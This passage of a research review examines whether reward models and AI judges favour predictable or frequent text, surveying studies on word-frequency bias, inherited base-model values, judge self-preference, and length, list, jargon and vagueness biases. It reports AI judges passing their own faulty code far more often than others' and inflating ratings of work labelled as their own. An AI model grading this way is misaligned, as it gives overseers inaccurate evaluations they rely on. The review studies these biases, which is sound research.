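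They then looked up how common each word is in a large collection of British English and tested whether the logarithm of its frequency predicted its score. They repeated this for two more questions, about the "best" and "worst" thing ever. Cheerful words tend to be common and also suit a question about the greatest thing, so a second analysis controlled for each word's emotional tone. The table shows how many of the ten reward models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words.

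| Question | Frequency alone | Controlling for emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Christian and colleagues write that the control did not abolish the effect. For the two positive questions, though, it cut the number of significant results from 18 out of 20 to 7. Some of that drop may be due to lower statistical power, if the second analysis covered only words rated for emotional tone. The "worst" question gives stronger evidence. Cheerful words are common but make bad answers to it, so their low scores should have hidden a preference for frequent words. Most models showed that preference anyway.

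These counts show how widespread the preference is but not how strong. With thousands of words in an analysis, even a tiny slope can be statistically significant. One Gemma-based model ranked the rare words "felicity" and "sonder", which was coined in 2012, third and eighth in its entire vocabulary.

Frequency is also only a rough stand-in for surprisal, because surprisal depends on the question. Christian and colleagues listed the tokens that Gemma's language models rated most likely to start an answer. "The" was often near the top, and "Pizza" and "Chocolate" also ranked high for a base model. The reward models put none of these at the top and favoured words such as "love" and "freedom", so their scores do not simply copy the base model's probabilities. The comparison is imperfect because a language model's probability for "The" covers every answer that begins with that word, while the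 reward model scored "The" as the whole answer.

### Do people favour common words as much?

Some preference for common words could correctly reflect what people want. People may talk about love a great deal because it matters to them, and most would find "happiness" a better answer than "felicity". The 2025 study, however, describes its result as an "overvaluation of more frequent tokens", which assumes that frequency should not affect the score.

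The test is whether reward models prefer common words more strongly than people do. A reward model that had learned the human preference faithfully would show it at the same strength. If its scores rose more steeply with word frequency than human preferences do, the labels could not explain the excess, which would have to come from inheritance or exaggeration.

Christian and colleagues had human data that could have helped answer this question. They collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. The choices covered about 7,500 items, and the researchers had the ten reward models score the same items as the "greatest ever".

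The rankings agreed only moderately. The average Kendall correlation between a reward model and the website was 0.29, so they put two random items in the same order about 65% of the time. Between two reward models, the average correlation was 0.55, which corresponds to about 78%. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the reward models was 320. "Technology" fell from about 48th to 634th and "Computer" from about 96th to 1,353rd. The most striking gaps involved sex and identity groups. "Human sexual activity" fell from 45th to 5,913th, and "Black people" from about 203rd to 6,591st. All of these names consist of common words, so a preference for frequent words can't explain why the reward models ranked them so much lower.

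The study did not check whether the website's users also favoured common words, so it is unknown whether the reward models' preference is stronger than theirs. Even if it is, the users are an imperfect comparison, because they did not label the training data and they saw pictures alongside the names. Comparing the models with their training labels would be better, but preference datasets consist mostly of full answers and may contain too few single words to allow it.

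### From one word to a paragraph

A reward model's scores for single words may be a poor guide to its scores for paragraphs. It learned from full answers, so a single word is unfamiliar input. In a paragraph, context also determines much of each word's surprisal. "Pressure" is predictable after "lower air", and a rare technical term becomes predictable once the text has used it. A reward model could therefore favour common words without favouring predictable paragraphs.

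Christian and colleagues studied longer answers using an algorithm that swaps tokens in a string to raise its score. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68. The same model's best one-word answer to the original question scored 4.56. Text this garbled has very high surprisal, so low surprisal is not necessary for a high score. But the algorithm searches for the model's mistakes, and the model might still give higher scores to predictable wording in ordinary answers.

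People read an answer after seeing the prompt, but reward models may make too little use of it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompts in a Llama-based reward model's training data with random ones. The score gaps between chosen and rejected answers stayed centred near their original values. This can happen because the training loss falls whenever the gap within a pair grows, whether or not the model uses the prompt.

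Mao and colleagues split the score gap between the two answers in each pair into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not. The prompt-free part is the amount that, when subtracted from the gap, gives each answer a 50% chance of winning on average across the prompts that might have led to those two answers. If the gap is 3, 2 and 1 points under three equally plausible prompts, the prompt-free part is 2, because subtracting it leaves gaps of 1, 0 and −1. Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free part improved the reward model.

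They did not measure surprisal, but their result affects how to measure it. If reward models partly ignore the prompt, an answer's surprisal without the prompt might predict its score better than its surprisal with the prompt, even though surprisal with the prompt is closer to what a reader experiences.

### Reward and the styles of particular models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether more probable paragraphs get higher scores from reward models. In the study, 24 language models wrote 4,800 answers to real user prompts. Five reward models scored the answers, and ten other language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families computed how probable each answer was.

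For each language model, they divided the answer's log-likelihood by its length in bytes. Using bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split words differently. They then subtracted the other nine models' median. The result, called panel-relative cross-entropy, is high when one model assigns the answer an unusually high probability compared with the rest. They correlated this result with the reward.

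The table gives the rank correlations. The second column averages their absolute values over all ten language models, and the others show individual results. "Own base" is the language model in the panel that matches the one the reward model was built on.

| Reward model | Average size | Qwen2.5 7B | Own base | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.12 |
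| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | None in panel | −0.23 |

An average correlation of about 0.1 corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks, and the largest correlation, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%. The correlations remained significant when Fein and colleagues changed the length measure, the averaging method and the set of language models.

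However, relative likelihood measures how much more predictable a text is for one model than for others, so it can be high even when the text is hard to predict. Suppose one answer has a surprisal of 0.6 bits per byte under Qwen2.5 7B and a median of 0.7 under the other models, while a second has 0.9 under Qwen and a median of 1.2. The second answer is less predictable on both figures, but its relative likelihood is higher because its surprisal under Qwen is 0.3 bits per byte below the median, compared with 0.1 for the first. Fein and colleagues subtract the median to remove what makes a text common in general and leave what is specific to one model's style. A reward model could therefore strongly favour predictable text and show no correlation with relative likelihood.

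In the individual results, all five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5 7B, which none of them was built on. This also counts against the idea that reward models simply favour text to which their own base model assigns a high probability, because the highest values would then be in the "own base" column. The smaller of the two Qwen-based reward models even gave slightly lower scores to text to which its own base model assigned a relatively high probability.

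Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their training data. That can't be why the DeBERTa reward model favours Qwen2.5's style, because the reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Qwen2.5 7B may be better than the others at recognising good answers, in which case part of the correlation reflects quality. The analysis can't rule this out because it did not hold correctness or length fixed.

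### Can a linear correction remove the style bias?

Fein and colleagues reduced some biases by editing the reward model's internal state, a long list of numbers. To correct for length, they computed the difference between the average states for long and short answers, then removed each state's component along that direction before computing the score. This reduced the length bias, and similar corrections worked for expressions of uncertainty and, in some models, for the position of the right option in a list.

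They count style sensitivity among the biases that resist such a correction. They base this on how well a linear classifier can detect each feature from the internal state before and after they remove one direction. They measure detection by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random example with the feature above a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Feature | AUC before, across five reward models | AUC after removing one direction |
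|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

A linear classifier could detect length almost perfectly in four of the five models but style only partly. The rest of the style signal may be encoded nonlinearly in the internal state, in which case a linear correction would leave it intact. But after the correction, the classifier detected style no better than length, so its partial detection of style beforehand is weak evidence that style is harder to correct. Fein and colleagues do not report the direct test, which would be to remove a style direction and check whether the correlations with reward fell.

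### What reward models inherit from their base models

Changing the base model while keeping the labels changes what a reward model favours. In 2025, Christian and colleagues noticed that two reward models from the same developer gave their top scores to different answers when the question was what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based model scored "love" highest, and the Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. Their follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used 54 versions of the question and a psychological dictionary of agency words, such as "success", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends", which concern relationships.

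Among the same ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The underlying language models' probabilities for these words differed in the same way, even before they were trained as assistants.

To rule out other causes, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It narrowed until about a third of the way through the run and then stayed roughly constant.

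More data reduced the gap further. In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, overcoming most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. HelpSteer, the source of the typicality weight, yields only about 28,000. Even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B and the other two. A large gap also remained between two publicly available reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

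These experiments show inheritance for one pair of values. They suggest that a base model's probabilities can affect rewards even after a normal amount of preference training, which a preference for predictable text would require. But because they compare base models with each other, they cannot detect a preference for predictable text that Llama, Gemma and Qwen all pass on. The words differed in meaning as well as probability, so pretraining may have shaped how the models represent "freedom" and "love" in a way that affects both the words' probabilities and their rewards, without one causing the other.

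Inheritance would matter most when the assistant and the reward model come from the same base model. The argument that typicality bias narrows an assistant's answers assumes that the reward favours text the assistant is already likely to produce, which would be more plausible if the two share a base. Developers have a reason to use a shared base, because Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can work much worse when the two models have different lineages. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own lineage slightly higher on average, a result that Fein and colleagues cite.

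### The missing regression

The obvious test is to regress a reward model's score on an answer's surprisal, controlling for length and correctness. No published study appears to have done this.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' answers are, comes close to testing whether reward models favor predictable text. It correlates human ratings of answers with the answers' perplexity and, separately, with their reward model scores. These correlations do not determine how perplexity and reward relate to each other. If low perplexity and high reward each had a correlation of 0.3 with human ratings, the correlation between them could be anything from −0.82 to 1.

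RewardBench 2 limits how large the effect can be, at least for short answers. On its questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the leading reward models score between 67 and 89 out of 100. Any preference among equally correct answers, for predictable wording or anything else, is therefore usually smaller than the preference for a correct answer over a wrong one.

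Fein and colleagues have already computed most of what the regression needs, and they have published their code and data. The data include rewards from five models, length in bytes and likelihoods under ten language models for each of 4,800 answers. Their analysis removed general predictability by subtracting the panel's median likelihood, and the regression could measure it by using that median as the predictor. The answers are also labelled as chosen or rejected, which would give a rough control for quality, though not for correctness.

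## Do AI judges prefer text they find predictable?

Nobody seems to have regressed a reward model's scores on surprisal, but researchers have run similar tests on AI judges. An AI judge is a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one, or grades a single answer against written criteria. Judges matter here because they supply many of the labels that reward models learn from. For example, GPT-4 labelled the UltraFeedback dataset. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) lists selecting preference data among the normal uses of judges.

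Researchers can only estimate a human labeller's surprisal, but they can compute an AI judge's surprisal exactly if they have access to the model's weights. This is possible because the same network that picks an answer also assigns a probability to every token in it.

However, reading effort cannot explain why an AI judge would prefer predictable text, because a standard language model does no more computation for an unexpected token than for an expected one. Any such preference must have another cause, which might also affect reward models, since they are built from language models too.

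### Comparing a judge's picks with people's

In a typical test, the judge receives a prompt and two answers labelled A and B. The researcher takes the probabilities the judge gives to "A" and "B" as its verdict and rescales them to add up to 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, answer A scores 0.75. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the researcher swaps the answers and repeats the test. If the same answer scores 0.55 in second place, its final score is the average, 0.65.

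Even an unbiased judge, like a fair human labeller, would pick the answer with lower perplexity more often than not. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore used people as a benchmark. They took 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. For each pair, they computed how much the judge's perplexity, given the prompt, differed between the two answers. They then grouped pairs with similar differences and calculated how often the judge and the users picked answer A in each group. If predictable answers win only because they are better, the judge and the users should favour them about equally.

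Four of the six judges in this test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the users did. All four were open chat models from 2023 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Judges from Meta's later Llama 2 and Llama 3 families also favoured low perplexity more strongly than people.

The study mainly aimed to explain self-preference, judges' tendency to favour their own answers. All the judges had lower perplexity, on average, for text they had written themselves. But at the same perplexity gap, the four judges picked their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own writing because it is familiar to them, and would favour equally familiar writing from anyone else.

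GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference, but its perplexities were not available, so the study could not test whether predictability explains that preference. When users preferred GPT-4's answer to another model's, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The study uses the difference, 0.52, as its measure of bias, but an unbiased judge could also score highly on it. Suppose GPT-4's answer is truly better in 90% of pairs and users pick the worse answer 10% of the time, whichever model wrote it. Users would then be wrong in half of the pairs where they prefer the other answer. A perfect judge would agree with users in 99% of the pairs where they prefer GPT-4's answer and 50% of the pairs where they prefer the other, a difference of 0.49.

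Errors in the human labels could also affect the perplexity comparison. If predictable answers are better on average, careless users will favour them less consistently than a careful judge does. Ties could have a similar effect, because Chatbot Arena users can declare a tie, while the scoring method divides all of the judge's probability between A and B. The study also did not control for length, which affects both perplexity and judges' picks.

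### Judges and their relatives

Awuni and colleagues controlled for more of these factors. They had one model from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answer 194 chat prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. The judge and the answering model in each family were different sizes, so no judge saw its own answers, but the two models are related. Each family's answers received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other three judges.

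Answers from a judge's own model family were also much more predictable to the judge. Their average surprisal was 0.69 nats per token, compared with 1.38 for other answers, so a typical token was about twice as probable. The researchers fitted a regression that controlled for quality, style and length. When they added the judge's likelihood for each answer, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

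The researchers describe this fall as a statistical association and do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Another factor, for example a shared standard for what a good answer contains, could make a related model's answer both more predictable and more likely to be preferred. The likelihoods also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. To check the role of quality, the researchers added labels from two human annotators for 248 pairs, and the family effect stayed about the same size.

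Likelihood itself had a modest effect. A lead of one standard deviation in likelihood raised the odds that judges supported an answer by about 15%, enough to move a 50% chance to 54%. The true effect may be larger, because 55% of the judges' verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, and the study counted these as ties.

### Is perplexity enough to explain the bias?

If judges favour their own writing only because it is predictable, self-preference should disappear among answers with equal perplexity. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with judges that mark individual requirements as met or not met. Software can determine the correct verdict in two of their three benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming problems with tests) and IFEval (instructions such as "no commas"). HealthBench, which covers medical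 conversations, has no such check, so they used a majority vote of five judges.

The self-preference ratio is based on how often a judge wrongly passes requirements that an answer fails. It divides this error rate for the judge's own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, for instance, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models' programs, a ratio of about 20.

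To control for perplexity, they took nine judges with public weights and, for each one, sorted all the answers into four equal groups by how predictable that judge found them. The table shows the ratio in the most predictable group. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Benchmark | Self-preference ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10–2.61 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01–1.06 |
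| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89–1.03 |

Pombal and colleagues take the first two results as evidence that perplexity does not fully explain self-preference. But the HealthBench ratio is too close to 1 to matter much in practice, and IFEval shows no self-preference. A judge's own answers may also be the most predictable ones within the group, so the grouping may not fully control for predictability. The other three groups contain too few of the judges' own answers to settle the question.

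The LiveCodeBench result is the clearest exception, and it has a plausible cause other than a preference for predictable text. A model that misinterprets a programming problem when it writes the code may misinterpret it in the same way when it grades the code. It would then pass its own mistakes regardless of how predictable they were.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether judges prefer some languages for reasons other than perplexity. They gave judges a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, often with one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. They told the judges to ignore the language, but most favoured English answers when the question was in English.

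To measure perplexity fairly, the researchers had the judge answer the question freely. GPT-4.1 then rewrote each exam answer in the style of the judge's reply, and the researchers computed perplexity only over the words that carried the answer. In the comparisons they plotted for M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained as a judge, the correlation between the perplexity gap and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. The perplexity gap therefore accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

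Even this correlation overstates the judge's preference for predictable wording. A model that has learned the capital of France gives "Paris" a high probability and also correctly picks it, so factual knowledge alone would produce a negative correlation.

When the perplexity gap was the same, the judge still favoured an English answer more if the other answer was in Chinese than if both were in English. Adding language to the regression improved its predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that part of this remaining bias could be measurement error, because the rewriting did not remove every difference in style. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, since models split text in some languages into many more tokens than in others.

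### Training makes stories more predictable

These studies tested finished models, so they cannot show when a preference for predictable text arises. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models through training, because training that makes a model write more predictably might also teach it to reward predictable writing.

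The OLMo-2 and Zephyr families each have a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (which trains the model to imitate example answers) and a version after preference training with DPO. OLMo-2 also has a final version trained further with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. Zephyr starts from Mistral 7B and ends with DPO.

Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured average surprisal per token in two ways. One measure was the surprisal under the other family's base model. The other was the surprisal under the fully trained model in the writer's own family, minus the surprisal under that family's base model. A negative result means that training made this kind of story more predictable to that family's model.

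| Version that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, outside view | OLMo-2, family view (nats) | Zephyr, outside view | Zephyr, family view (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.92 nats | +0.43 | 2.11 nats | +0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −0.12 | −24.9% | −0.14 |
| DPO | −7.0% | −0.57 | −24.0% | −0.33 |
| Further reinforcement learning | −7.7% | −0.58 | No such version | No such version |

The stories became more predictable to an outside reader almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, before the models had trained on any preference pairs. DPO then made them very slightly less predictable, even though the typicality weight estimated from HelpSteer implied that biased labels could make an assistant's prose markedly more predictable.

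The family view kept falling during DPO, so preference training moved the stories towards a style that the trained model predicts more easily. These figures exaggerate the total change because the base and final versions each helped to score their own stories, and models predict their own text easily. OLMo-2's two middle versions did not score their own stories, and the score still fell from −0.12 to −0.57 between them.

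### The judges' taste hardly changed

Each version then judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. Base models cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers ended the prompt with an unfinished sentence saying which response was better and recorded the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word. A regression related these picks to the difference in surprisal between the two stories, controlling for length.

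Before interpreting the results, they checked that each judge could tell a story from the same words in random order. The table shows the results for two questions, and how much each judge leaned towards predictable stories when asked which story was better. The lean is the change, in percentage points, in the probability of picking a story when it is more predictable than the other by the average gap within a pair (0.40 nats per token for OLMo-2's judges and 0.33 for Zephyr's). It is calculated from the paper's regression slopes.

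| Judge | Lean towards predictable story | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose the intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | +2.3 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | +1.9 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, DPO | +2.6 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | +2.8 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | −0.8 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | −0.8 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, DPO | −2.5 | 98% | 40% |

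No trained judge favoured predictable stories by as much as one point more than its base model did. Because the test used only ten prompts, the researchers also calculated the largest increase that the data could not rule out. This was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for pairs with unusually wide gaps. OLMo-2's small initial preference could therefore have doubled without being detected.

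The typicality weight estimated from HelpSteer's human ratings implies a 5.7-point preference for the more typical text at a gap of 0.40 nats. OLMo-2's judges showed less than half that preference, and Zephyr's slightly preferred the less typical text. The comparison is rough because short stories differ from chat answers.

It is also unclear whether the judges lean toward or away from predictable text. Every pair contained stories from two different training stages, so the more predictable story usually came from the more heavily trained model. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for training stage, the estimates for OLMo-2's DPO and final judges changed sign. A judge that prefers predictable writing would look the same in these data as one that prefers the content of later models' stories.

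Training had a much larger effect on how the judges responded to the word "creative". Every trained judge failed the check when asked which story was more creative. Most gave the same letter regardless of the order of the stories, but Zephyr's fine-tuned judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", which would be the opposite of preferring predictable text.

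Under this question, the average disagreement between a judge's picks in the two display orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr. Both families also became more inclined to pick longer stories, although OLMo-2's judges increasingly favoured shorter ones when asked which story was better.

### Less predictable stories were often worse

A cleaner test would use pairs of stories by the same writer that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of creating such pairs with Zephyr's final model.

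First, they asked the model for a story that it would give a probability below 10%. These stories were no less predictable than its ordinary ones, perhaps because it used stock melodrama such as apocalypses and hidden rooms. Next, they raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which makes unlikely words more common, and surprisal rose by 0.77 nats per token. Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, with a gap of 0.18 nats.

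The two researchers then rated four pairs from each of the last two methods for coherence, without knowing which story was which. They had decided in advance that every story in the less predictable set must score at least 3 out of 5, with a median of at least 4. Both sets failed. The high-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while the ordinary stories paired with them all scored 5. In one high-temperature story, a river appeared on a map and was then described as having vanished centuries earlier. In the pairs of ordinary stories, the less predictable ones scored 4.5, 4, 2 and 1. These pairs were a severe test because the researchers had picked those with the widest gaps in predictability.

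The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs. They never showed the pairs to an AI judge, because a judge that favoured the predictable stories might have been right to prefer them. Eight pairs and two raters are too few to establish how predictability relates to quality in general, but the failed experiment exposes a weakness in the other studies. If a small model's less predictable text is often worse, a correlation between perplexity and a judge's picks may mostly reflect the judge choosing better text.

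### Can both sets of results be right?

The studies of finished models found that judges favour text with low perplexity, while the study of training stages found that this preference barely grew. Both findings can be true if the preference comes from pretraining and later training does not change it. That explanation fits OLMo-2, whose base model already had most of the final model's preference, but not Zephyr, whose base model had no such preference.

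Evidence on self-preference also points to pretraining. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts on their own answers with the combined verdicts of three strong models. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own answers by 25.6 percentage points, while the version trained as an assistant overrated its own by only 0.2. The bias was also smaller in larger models, falling from 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 assistant with 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

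Chen and colleagues changed the wording of the answers but did not measure perplexity. In a different comparison, the bias of the base Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when another model rewrote both answers in the same style. The rewriting presumably made the two answers more equally familiar to the judge, so a preference for familiar wording could explain the drop, but so could a preference for the judge's own style.

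Differences in method could explain the rest of the conflict. Wataoka and colleagues used each judge's own perplexities, whereas the story study measured predictability with base models, so it could miss a preference for text that is predictable only to the trained judge. Its judges also never scored stories written by models from their own family, where such a preference should be strongest. Finally, chat answers often contain facts, and a judge trained on those facts will find correct answers more predictable and also rate them higher. This doesn't apply to stories, which have no correct ending.

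The evidence from finished models covers more judges and more realistic prompts than the story study, but it separates predictability from quality less well. The story study is better designed to detect the effect of training, but it covers only two small model families and ten prompts. Given both, many judges probably favour familiar chat answers to some degree, but preference training is unlikely to be the main source. Judges also differ in their other biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four models, and concludes that developers who collect AI labels need to choose the judge carefully.

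### Frontier judges in 2026

The closest evidence on recent commercial models comes from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 sentences, so that writing style would not differ between models. The judges then rated these selections on a seven-point scale.

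Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher on average. But other judges also tended to rate the same selections highly. Two judges barely distinguished between selections, giving one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time on every criterion. After the researchers excluded those two and controlled for selection quality and each judge's strictness, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

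Chae and colleagues argue that this counts against familiarity as the cause of self-preference, because each model had a recognisable pattern of choices that should have seemed familiar to it. But all the models chose from the same ready-made sentences, so the judges had little of their own wording to recognise. If self-preference comes from predictable wording, it should disappear under these conditions. The experiment tested whether judges favour familiar choices and did not measure perplexity.

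A second experiment found a bias that predictability cannot easily explain. The researchers told judges, truthfully or not, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Judges rated the same selection 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second. In a follow-up with research proposals, the first label raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility ratings.

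Outsiders usually cannot compute the probability a closed model assigns to a text, so the perplexity test is still hard to run on the leading commercial judges. But five of the ten judges in this study have public weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Researchers could repeat the Chatbot Arena comparison with those models while holding length and correctness fixed.

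## Do length, formatting and style biases come from reading effort?

Researchers know much more about other biases in preference data than about any preference for predictable text. Answers that are long, use lists, flatter the reader or sound confident tend to win comparisons more often than their quality warrants. If people choose what is easy to read, and reward models learn this from their choices, reading effort should explain at least some of these biases.

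The effort account has two versions, which make different predictions about length. If labellers want to save total effort, they should choose short answers. If they only notice how smoothly an answer reads, effort per word matters, and they should not mind a long answer made of easy words. The table compares these predictions with the evidence for seven features.

| Feature | Prediction of the effort account | People | Reward models |
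|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Total effort: reject long answers. Effort per word: accept them if the words are easy | Often choose longer answers, but reject padding | An older model favours length; several newer ones penalise it |
| Lists and headings | Favour them, if the layout helps readers | Strongly favour them | Favour them about as often |
| Jargon | Reject it | Reject it in one study, rate it slightly higher in another | Choose it about half the time |
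| Vagueness | Favour it, if general wording is easier to predict | Experts prefer specific answers | Favour vague answers |
| Flattery | Slightly favour it, because it echoes the user's words | No clear preference | Mixed results |
| Confident tone | Total effort: slightly favour it, because hedges add words. Effort per word: no clear prediction | Favour it, and overlook errors | Favour it |
| Grammatical fluency | Favour it | Favour it, sometimes over accuracy | Not tested separately in these studies |

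Jargon is the most informative feature for testing whether reading effort explains these biases. It makes text harder to read but can also make the writer seem expert, so raters should avoid it if they prefer easy text and favor it if they prefer apparent expertise. Grammar is the least informative feature, because an ungrammatical answer is both harder to read and worse.

### Changing one feature at a time

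Ordinary preference data cannot isolate these features because, for example, a longer answer usually contains more facts too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, and then to rewrite the result to remove it. It compared the two rewrites so that both answers would carry any other traces of rewriting. One plain answer about exercise includes the phrase "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", while the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

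For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs, and the majority judgment on each pair counted. The researchers compared these judgments with the scores of four reward models, built on Llama and Gemma and trained on the same Skywork preference data.

| Exaggerated feature | How often people chose it | How often reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Lists and structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
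| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |

People reached a clear majority on about 90 pairs per feature, so the human figures for length and jargon have margins of error of 8 to 10 points. The gaps of about 26 points between people and reward models are too large to be due to chance.

These percentages count how often the exaggerated version scored higher, however small its lead. A reward model that gave every list a bonus of 0.1 points could score the list higher in almost every pair with matching content, even if any real difference in quality would outweigh the bonus. The 89.5% figure therefore shows that the preference for structure is consistent but doesn't measure how strong it is.

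The study also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but the difference in sign matters more than the difference in size. The reward model tended to favour the exaggerated answers, while people slightly disfavoured them, so the model had not simply copied human preferences.

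### Length

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the answers Chatbot Arena users preferred averaged 192 words, while the ones they rejected averaged 160. At four words a second, the extra 32 words take eight seconds to read, far longer than more predictable wording would save. People who were mainly trying to save effort would not prefer the longer answers.

The size of the length preference varies widely. The volunteers whose labels OASST-ETC used also favoured longer answers, but *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports that the chosen answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data are only about three words longer on average than the rejected ones. Adding length as a separate input to the paper's best reward model raised its pairwise accuracy from 72% to 75%, while adding a toxicity score raised it to 78%.

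Effort per word is a more plausible explanation for length bias, because average surprisal usually falls as a text gets longer. But it implies that people should tolerate padding, and they chose the padded answer in only a third of the rewritten pairs. This test doesn't fully isolate length, since lengthening an answer also changes its wording. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that verbose rewrites may differ from the originals in perplexity, fluency or style. In one example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training", which probably takes more effort per word to read.

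A simpler explanation for both results is that people want information. Longer answers usually contain more of it, but padding adds none. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly splits AI judges' length bias into an answer's desirability and its "information mass". A preference for information works against a preference for low surprisal, because an answer that tells readers things they could not have guessed must contain some words they could not predict.

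Fein and colleagues tested reward models with school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers took one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. They then had the same model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the original and expanded correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

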